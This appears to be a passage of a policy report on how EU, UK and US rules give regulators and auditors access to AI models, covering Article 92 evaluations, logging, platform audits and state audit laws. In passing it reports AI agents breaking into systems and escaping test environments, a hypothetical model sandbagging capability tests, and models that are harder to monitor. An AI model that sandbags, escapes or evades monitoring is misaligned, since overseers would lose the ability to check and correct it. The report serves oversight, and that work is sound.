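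CCIA Europe wanted the clause on disabling logs removed. It argued that logs document access and help keep the model secure, and that disabling them conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 of the Act to protect models with systemic risk. Disabling logs could also breach rules that other authorities enforce, such as those on data protection. CCIA Europe proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments instead.

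Both sides describe real risks. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation, missing logs would make it harder to identify the thief. But a company that keeps full logs has a copy of the regulator's tests. Even with logging disabled, the provider still knows which account or channel it opened for the Commission and could direct those queries to a safer model.

The condition "to the extent necessary" allows a narrower order, under which the provider stops recording questions and answers but still records who connects and whether anyone copies files. The regulation doesn't require the order to be limited in this way, and it doesn't expressly require the Commission to keep its own record of what its evaluators do.

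### From the draft to the final text

The draft said the provider might have to "disable and remove" logging measures, but the final text says only "disable". According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft required access "in a timely and effective manner". The final text replaces this with "without undue delay" and adds the time limit in the decision. The requirement that access suit the objectives of the evaluation also appears to be new, since it is close to what AI & Partners proposed to replace the employee clause.

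The table compares the final text with requests by CCIA Europe and the Future of Life Institute, for which Uuk wrote. A match doesn't show that a submission caused a change, because the Commission also heard from others.

| Request | From | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Use APIs first and deeper access only as a last resort | CCIA Europe | Not met: no order of preference |
| Keep logs running | CCIA Europe | Not met, although "and remove" is gone |
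| Delete the power to order interim measures | CCIA Europe | Not met |
| Let providers object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Partly met: they may submit "reasoned observations" but have no veto |
| Allow at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe | Partly met: at least 21 days, up from 14 |
| Consult providers on how to share real-time data | CCIA Europe | Partly met: the Commission may invite proposals |
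| Match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk | Uuk | Not met: no rule on length |
| Cover versions without safety measures as well as with them | Uuk | Not met expressly, but the open list leaves room for it |
| Tighten the rules on experts' independence | Uuk | Partly met: experts must declare their interests, but may work for a provider afterwards |
| Publish summaries of the findings | Uuk | Not met |

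CCIA Europe bases its request for "API first" on a reading of Article 92 in which the word "further" separates APIs from more intrusive means. APIs expose less of a company's technology, but requiring API tests first would delay officials who already know that queries can't answer their question. The Act also allows evaluations for compliance only when documents are insufficient, so in those cases officials have already tried to manage without access to the model.

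The association also argued that an implementing regulation can't create powers that the Act doesn't contain. This argument is weak against the list of access types, because weights and infrastructure fit easily within "further appropriate technical means and tools". It is stronger against interim measures, which let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but according to Cornelißen a structured dialogue usually comes first. Uuk argues that interim measures are necessary for a fast response to serious harm, but that doesn't show that the Act authorizes them. If a provider challenges such a measure, the EU's courts will have to decide whether it does.

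Uuk requests versions without safety measures to show what a model can do before its developer trains or filters it to refuse. A test of the finished product can miss abilities that a user might unlock by getting round the safeguards. The rule has no express wording on such versions, which leaves room for dispute. The Commission can argue that such a version is an "element" of the model that the evaluation needs. A provider might answer that it is a different model that the company never put on the market.

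The final rules on experts are stricter than the draft in one respect. The draft covered an expert's contracts in the previous 12 months with the provider under evaluation. The European Commission must now also consider contracts with any other provider, over at least the same period. Uuk wanted the rules to also cover research funding, free computing power and advisory roles, which can create dependence without an employment contract. But he also asked for a transitional period until August 2028 in which people could move straight from a provider into evaluation, because so few others have the skills.

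### An access decision for one suspected risk

Suppose a provider's tests show that its new model can't break into a well-protected company network. The scientific panel suspects that the model is sandbagging and alerts the AI Office. The AI Office consults the Board and opens a structured dialogue, in which it learns that the provider tested only the version with safety training. The Commission's decision could then contain the following terms.

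| Part of the decision | Terms in this invented case |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, purpose and reasons | Article 92(1)(b); to establish whether the model can break into networks without human help; the panel's alert and the gap in the company's tests |
| Versions of the model | The released version with its safety filters, and a version without safety training or filters |
| Technical means | An API that accepts raw text and returns the full written reasoning; permission to retrain both versions on the provider's servers |
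| Minimum performance | 4,000 complete test runs a day |
| Logs | The provider stops recording questions and answers but keeps records of connections and copied files |
| Evaluators | AI Office staff and two members of the scientific panel |
| Time | Access within 10 working days, lasting for 30 working days |
| Fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million for failure to provide access |

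The evaluators plan 50 attempts at each of 400 hacking tasks on both versions, or 40,000 runs in total. At 4,000 runs a day, this takes ten days and leaves time to retrain the models and repeat the tests. If the provider allowed only 400 runs a day, the first round alone would take 100 days.

The decision includes permission to retrain because retraining was the most effective method in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. The evaluators can retrain the model on the provider's servers, so they don't need their own copy of the weights. They don't need the source code either. If the suspicion were instead that the weights were easy to steal, the decision would cover access to the hosting infrastructure and might not include queries.

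### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Article 92 gives access to the Commission and the experts it appoints. Private evaluators who test a model before its release depend on the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission received in July 2025. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code and that Meta declined.

Companies that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get enough access to do the work, which can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, written reasoning, and the versions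 with the fewest safety measures, which the later regulation doesn't mention.

How much access a company must give depends on what is "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The code gives three reference points: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues based their three access levels on these. According to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

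These reference points allow the standard to rise without an amendment to the code. But best practice is a weak standard when most companies give outsiders little access. The provider also makes the first judgement about what its model needs. Unlike the Commission, an evaluator who finds the access inadequate can't adopt a binding decision. But the AI Office can ask a signatory afterwards how it chose its evaluators and what it let them see.

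### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

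In September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The power in Article 92 belongs to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA. Cornelißen does not mention an access decision behind these tests.

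In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Claude models. On 6 November, it also asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.

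On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet ordered either company to give it access to a model under Article 92. It could do so before or after opening proceedings.

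If the replies are insufficient, the Commission could evaluate the models to check compliance. But querying a model wouldn't show how many break-ins its agents had carried out. That evidence is mostly in logs and transcripts, so a further demand for documents may be more useful than API access. An evaluation would be better for assessing whether the models are likely to carry out more break-ins.

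The Commission may also have to defend its jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that some legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts rejected this reading, a provider could refuse access to a model it had never released, however broad the list in Article 2 is.

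## European and British access rules for high-risk AI systems and online platforms

The AI Act sets an order of access for high-risk AI systems, although CCIA Europe did not get the "API first" rule it wanted for general-purpose models. Officials start with documents and data, and can demand a company's most closely guarded material only if these are not enough. EU law on online platforms and the UK's Online Safety Act mostly let the regulator choose the form of access case by case.

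### Documents first, source code last

An AI system counts as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most of these systems.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* page requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, as far as the authorities' tasks require. Providers may have to give access to the data through an API, whereas the API access in Article 92 is to the model itself.

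Paragraph 13 covers source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, for example on accuracy and data quality.
- Tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Authorities can also query many systems without the provider's help. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely.

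Some systems also need a certificate before they go on sale. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, examines them in the stages set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*:

1. It reads the technical documentation and, where necessary, gets full access to the data sets.
2. It can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
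3. If it has exhausted all other reasonable means and they have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights.

The last stage of access is harder for a notified body to reach than for an authority under Article 74. The authority can request source code once the earlier checks have proved insufficient, even if it could still try others. A notified body must also have exhausted every reasonable alternative.

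The two rules also cover different material, since Article 74 mentions source code but not the trained model, while Annex VII mentions the model but not source code. The difference matters for hiring and credit tools because their providers assess their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. No notified body therefore asks for a hiring tool's weights, and the national authority has an express right to its source code but not its weights. The authority could argue that the weights are part of the "embedded software" that general market surveillance law lets it inspect, but the provider could reply that Article 74 sets the limits for AI.

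### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

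Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed other rules, including those that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, the access rights therefore apply to almost no systems.

Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, the requirements apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model, and an authority could not show that it needs the source code to check compliance, because the requirements don't apply to the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

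### Who decides that the earlier stage was insufficient

A staged rule protects trade secrets by limiting how many people handle them. Authorities in 27 countries will supervise high-risk systems, and each extra copy of a company's code increases the risk of a theft or leak. The stages also stop officials from routinely demanding code. However, the order doesn't strictly follow sensitivity, because the first stage includes training data, which can be both valuable and personal.

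For many high-risk uses, staged access should hinder the auditor little, since Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access barely improves estimates of a fairness gap. An authority that suspects a hiring tool of favouring men can examine the training data and submit matched applications, and if these reveal an illegal gap, it has its evidence without needing the code.

Suppose an informant says that the tool gives top marks to any application containing a certain phrase, but doesn't know the phrase. The documents don't mention it, and 10,000 test applications produce nothing unusual. The provider can argue that the tests were sufficient because the tool passed them. The authority can reply that they were insufficient because, as Casper and colleagues argue, queries can't rule out a backdoor. Article 74 doesn't assign the burden of proof, so the outcome may depend on the starting presumption,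 as in Cen and Alur's test. Requiring earlier checks to have failed makes deeper access hardest to get when a fault is well hidden, which is also when that access is most useful.

The authority makes the first judgement because it writes the reasoned request. A provider that disagrees can refuse and argue its case in court. Article 74 sets no deadline for any of these stages.

A notified body also judges for itself whether its earlier checks were enough. It has more leverage because, if the provider withholds the model, it can refuse the certificate and keep the product off the market. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so a body known for demanding model weights might lose customers. Annex VII limits this only slightly, by requiring the provider to declare that it hasn't applied to another body at the same time.

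When a high-risk system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the national authority investigating the system can ask the AI Office to enforce access if it cannot get the information it needs about the model despite all appropriate efforts. The text of Article 75 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the AI Office 30 days to supply the authority with whatever information the Office considers relevant.

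### The AI Office's shorter route

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for two groups of AI systems: those built into very large online platforms or search engines, and those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model.

For these systems, the AI Office has the staged rights in Article 74, which it can exercise by simple request or binding decision. The new Article 75a also lets it order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power has no stages, so officials don't have to try documents first, and the provision doesn't mention source code or weights.

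A company could object that the AI Office can't use the broad power to avoid the conditions on source code. According to Recital 33 of the Omnibus, which partly supports this objection, the office may not use one general power to avoid specific conditions that the law sets on a related one. The AI Office could answer that the access order is a separate power, which Article 75a grants "in addition" to the general ones. The courts have not settled the question.

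The penalties for ignoring information requests and refusing access orders also differ. The AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores a binding request for information. It can fine a company for refusing an access order under the new power, but the list of reasons for daily payments doesn't expressly include such a refusal.

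Under the Omnibus, when a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission, rather than the provider, also assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays, but the notified body has less reason to fear losing a customer.

### Four routes into an online platform

The wording of the new access order closely follows that of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies use AI to recommend posts, select advertisements and remove illegal content, and the Act provides access to their systems in four ways.

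Under Article 37, each company must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor can request any necessary information at any time, including personal data, and the company should provide it without undue delay. The company should also give the auditor access to its algorithmic systems and test environments, provide staff to operate them, and help the auditor get data from contractors, such as firms that moderate posts.

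An auditor could, for example, ask an engineer to create a test account for a 14-year-old and watch what the platform recommends, without having to go through all the documents first. The company is not allowed to influence the auditor's methods, but the auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to judge its own compliance, so good access is of limited value if those benchmarks are too easy to meet.

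Article 40 requires companies to give regulators the data needed to monitor compliance and, on request, to explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them. It also gives access to data to researchers whom a regulator has vetted.

**Inspections.** Article 69 lets Commission officials enter a company's premises, copy records, and require the company to explain its IT systems and algorithms and give them access to both. They can bring outside experts.

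Article 72 (in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*) lets the Commission order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. In January 2025, for example, the Commission asked the social network X for access to some of its commercial APIs to study how X moderates content and how accounts go viral. Like the AI Office's new power, the Commission's power under Article 72 is not divided into stages.

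The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a platform builds an AI system into its service. According to recital 32 of the Omnibus, officials should start with the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. But they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An official who already has the data may therefore have to request it again under the other law.

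### Data transfer or a secure environment

Vetted researchers get data through the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires the coordinator to choose the form of access for each project. The coordinator can have the platform send the data to the researchers through a suitable interface, have the researchers work in a secure environment (a controlled computer system that the data does not leave), or choose another method.

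The regulation sets no fixed threshold or order of preference. The coordinator weighs the sensitivity of the data, the researchers' security measures and training, their plans for storing and destroying the data, any confidentiality agreements, and the platform's interest in protecting trade secrets. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data with a suggested form of access for each type, but the suggestions don't bind the coordinator.

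Suppose a team is studying how a video platform affects teenagers. If the team asks for weekly view counts by age group, the coordinator could let the platform send the files. If the team also asks for the viewing histories of 50,000 individual teenagers, the coordinator would have more reason to require a secure environment. The environment's operator would then have to show that each researcher has a personal login, that the environment has enough computing power for the project, and that it logs who uses the system.

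The platform may operate the secure environment, and could then learn a lot about the research from those logs. The Commission can order AI providers to disable such logging during its own evaluations, but researchers have no equivalent right. A coordinator worried about this can choose an environment run by a third party.

A platform can ask the coordinator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It can't automatically refuse because of its commercial interests. Under recital 21, those interests are a reason to change how researchers get access, for example by adding security conditions. The AI Act's stages protect a secret by delaying or preventing access to it, whereas this rule is meant to protect the secret while the researcher works with it, so nobody has to prove that a milder method failed.

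### How long researchers can wait

Case-by-case decisions also take time. If the platform objects at every opportunity, the following limits in the regulation and Article 40 apply.

| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
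| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

This adds up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, before any extension or court case. More than half of the working days are for the regulator's first decision. The coordinator can decline mediation, which would save up to 60 working days. The workload is uneven because many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it expects a high volume of applications.

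The procedure opened only on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC's *technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*. The first major penalty over researcher access came soon afterwards, but it was for breaching a simpler duty in the same article, which requires platforms to let eligible researchers use data already public.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act. It found that X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance by scraping (copying web pages automatically), and that its application process created unnecessary barriers for them. The fine also covered misleading "verified" badges and a deficient advertising archive. X had 90 working days to submit a plan to fix the problems with research access and advertising.

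The duty that X breached covers public data and involves no stages, mediation or secure environment. Even so, the decision came almost two years after proceedings opened in December 2023. Removing stages from a rule shortens the wait for access only if the company cooperates or the regulator can enforce the rule quickly.

### Remote viewing and audits by Ofcom

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search engines and services where users share content. Section 100 lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for this work, including information that a company would have to generate, for example by running a test.

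Ofcom can also require a company to let it remotely watch the company's systems and algorithms operate, or view the results of a test, in real time. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice. For instance, it could have a video service run its recommendation algorithm on invented child accounts and watch the results as they appear.

This access is narrower than black-box access because the company operates the system while Ofcom watches. Ofcom can specify the test, but it depends on the company to run it on the version the public uses. Live viewing makes it harder for the company to alter the results afterwards, but the company could still prepare a safer version during the notice period.

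Under Schedule 12 of the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can issue an audit notice requiring a company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, explain what they find, and let them observe how it runs the service. Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person, at the company's expense. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

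Under the Act, Ofcom may view a system or start an audit without first trying written questions, but any demand for information must be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of it. In its February 2025 guidance on its information powers, Ofcom explains how it intends to apply that test, including how it weighs the burden on the company. A company can cite the guidance when it objects to a notice, but Ofcom makes the initial decision on whether a less intrusive method would be enough.

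## American laws and bills that require access for private auditors

In American laws and bills that require audits of frontier AI companies, the developer generally chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it whatever access is "reasonably necessary" for the work. Ofcom, by contrast, can commission an outside expert's report itself and charge the company for it.

This rule is functional and doesn't mention APIs or weights. The access it guarantees depends on the task the law sets for the auditor. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety policy needs less access than one who has to judge whether the policy is good enough.

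### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies above certain computing and revenue thresholds. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

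Section 10(d) gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. Its only example is the unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the Act. At a minimum, then, the auditor can read the trade secrets and security details that developers may redact from the public versions.

The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor. It can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and it can restrict taking notes, copying files and removing them. The restrictions must serve to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the Act doesn't require them to be reasonable or limited to what is necessary for that purpose. An auditor who has to compare 200 internal test reports with a company's published promises, on site and without notes, could miss a contradiction even with access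 to everything.

The audit covers the duties in section 10. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Act doesn't set these thresholds itself, so a developer can pass the audit by following a lenient framework.

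The framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would be checking compliance with a framework that had been binding in Illinois for only a few weeks.

### Whether "materials" includes the model

The Act doesn't define "materials". The examples suggest a narrow reading, because taking notes and removing papers apply more to documents than to a running model. The audit also consists mostly of comparing records with promises.

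An auditor could argue for a broader reading by citing the words "all" and "including, but not limited to". The ban on false statements is a better argument, because it is part of section 10, and the auditor must report whether the developer complied with that section. For example, a developer might publish a statement that its model gives no useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. The developer's records show what its own tests found, but if those tests were weak, only new ones can show whether the statement is true.

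The developer could reply that the Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor only needs to know what the staff knew. That is a good answer if the company's tests were competent, but not if the auditor has specific reasons to doubt them. A request to query the model to check a particular published claim would therefore have some basis in the text, and a general request for the weights would have much less.

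Interviews raise the same problem, because the access clause doesn't mention staff. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority they need, which is hard to judge from documents.

### If an Illinois developer refuses

The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The list of violations includes failing to have an audit "as required by subsection (d)", but not refusing the auditor access. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials doesn't meet the Act's requirements. Even then, for a company at the revenue threshold of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, far below the maximum under the EU's AI Act.

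The Act gives the auditor no right to sue, but the audit report gives the auditor some leverage. The report must describe the audit's methods and the "nature of the information reviewed", so a careful reader could notice what is missing. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial auditing, an accountant who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. If AI auditors adopt the same practice, a developer's refusal to provide access will show in the audit's result. However, the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

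The developer also redacts the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. Even when the Attorney General asks to see the report, the Act provides for access "with redactions". An official deciding whether to sue could therefore have less information than the auditor had.

### Two access clauses in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a U.S. House of Representatives bill with two kinds of audit. Section 4(c) closely follows the Illinois audit, including the developer's broad power over security, but it gives the auditor more access, which must be "timely" and cover materials, records, personnel and systems. The word "personnel" makes clear that the auditor can interview staff. The word "systems" makes it harder to limit the auditor to documents, although a developer could argue that it means the company's computer systems and not its models.

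Section 5 requires each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This task requires more access than a compliance audit. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 15 per cent. A compliance auditor can confirm from the records that the company ran the test and respected the limit. An IVO also has to consider whether 20 per cent is a sensible limit and whether the model was sandbagging. The IVO could cite the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game to argue that permission to retrain the model is "reasonably necessary".

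The licensing process could help the IVO win that argument. To get a licence, it must submit a plan describing its benchmarks, technologies and methods, and how it will keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether the plan is adequate. If the approved plan includes retraining, a developer will find it hard to call retraining unnecessary. Unlike in the EU, a private body proposes the technical means and an official approves them in advance. However, an IVO looking for customers may propose a plan that requires little access.

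Section 5(e) entitles the IVO to access "upon request" for its assessments and ongoing monitoring. The developer's security terms must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer could probably require the IVO to work with the weights on the developer's servers, but it probably couldn't ban all note-taking unless it could explain why confidentiality agreements were not enough. Unlike section 4(c), the clause doesn't list cybersecurity or national security, but a developer could usually protect its weights as trade secrets.

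The IVO must also report limits on its work. Section 5(e) covers any "material limitation" on scope, access or information, and Section 5(f) covers "any limitations" on the IVO's ability to assess the framework thoroughly. Read together, they require the IVO to disclose whatever affected the assessment but not trivial inconveniences. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't remove a complaint about access before the government reads it. Officials can also demand the supporting materials.

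A developer that refuses access risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The same daily maximum applies to the compliance audit. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

The word "timely" is the weak point of both clauses, because a developer and an auditor may disagree about whether a two-week wait is timely. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the IVO has access "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording.

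### The bill's status in December 2026

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It draws on their broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

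The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning audits, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the update would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, so it is not yet clear whether the access clauses will change.

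*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a new version of the Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If the Act doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers.

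A federal law could replace the Illinois audit even without preempting stricter state laws. Illinois allows a developer to comply with its Act by following a federal law that requires equivalent or stricter audits, once the state's emergency management agency has designated that law.

### New York's bill leaves the level of access to regulation

Bill A11636 would add a yearly audit requirement to New York's law on frontier developers. The New York State Assembly (2026) sent it to the Committee on Science and Technology on 29 July. The developer would have to show the auditor everything it had submitted to the state office that enforces the law, unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

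These provisions resemble the Illinois Act's, but the New York bill also requires the state office to adopt regulations by July 2028 that set "the level of access" developers must provide, and to review those regulations every year. The office could specify query access or interviews, and revise these requirements as auditing methods improve. It would also have to write rules to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, so the developer wouldn't have sole control over security terms.

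The auditor would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements were consistent with the audit's findings. From 2029, developers could hire only auditors that the office had accredited. A developer that refused access would violate the new section and face the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

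### California regulates the auditor

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither gives auditors a right of access. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), covering their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Designation is voluntary, and the law expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. An IVO in California must therefore negotiate access by contract, as METR does.

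The law gives developers a reason to agree to an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the first version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That much larger benefit might have led developers to accept demanding access terms, but it would also have made a superficial certificate more harmful.

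The scope of the audit also changed. In July, a covered audit could be an audit of the AI system or model itself, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted version covers "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who examines a company's controls has a weaker argument for access to its model. Amendments in August also removed the provisions for state-written safety standards, which could have specified the access that an audit requires. BSA, a trade association for software companies, noted the removal with approval.

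The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, auditors must register before conducting a covered audit in California, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. They may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, so it should mention if a company denied the auditor access to test results, but the company doesn't have to provide them.

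On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also directed the agency to consult national experts and recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether IVOs should work on site at frontier companies. The recommendations were also to cover independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

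An IVO inside a company could watch decisions as staff make them and ask for records before anyone deletes them. It could also become too close to the people it assesses. Anthropic already has such arrangements with Faculty and METR, but it chose both organisations itself. The order calls only for recommendations, so requiring companies to admit an IVO would need further legislation.

### Hiring tools in New York City

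New York City has required AI audits for longer than any of these states. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city that it will use such a tool.

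Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the share of its applicants that the tool selects by the share in the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. The auditor normally uses records of past decisions, or test data if there are too few records. The law has no detailed rules on the auditor's access. Its duties fall on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor has no right to query the tool or to demand data from the vendor that built it.

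Records of the tool's decisions can be enough to calculate the required ratio, as Goyal and colleagues' results on fairness gaps would suggest. But an auditor can't tell from those records why the gap exists, or whether they leave out candidates who gave up before finishing an application.

Studies of New York City's Local Law 144 have found little visible compliance. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders can't check that decision without information that only the employer has.

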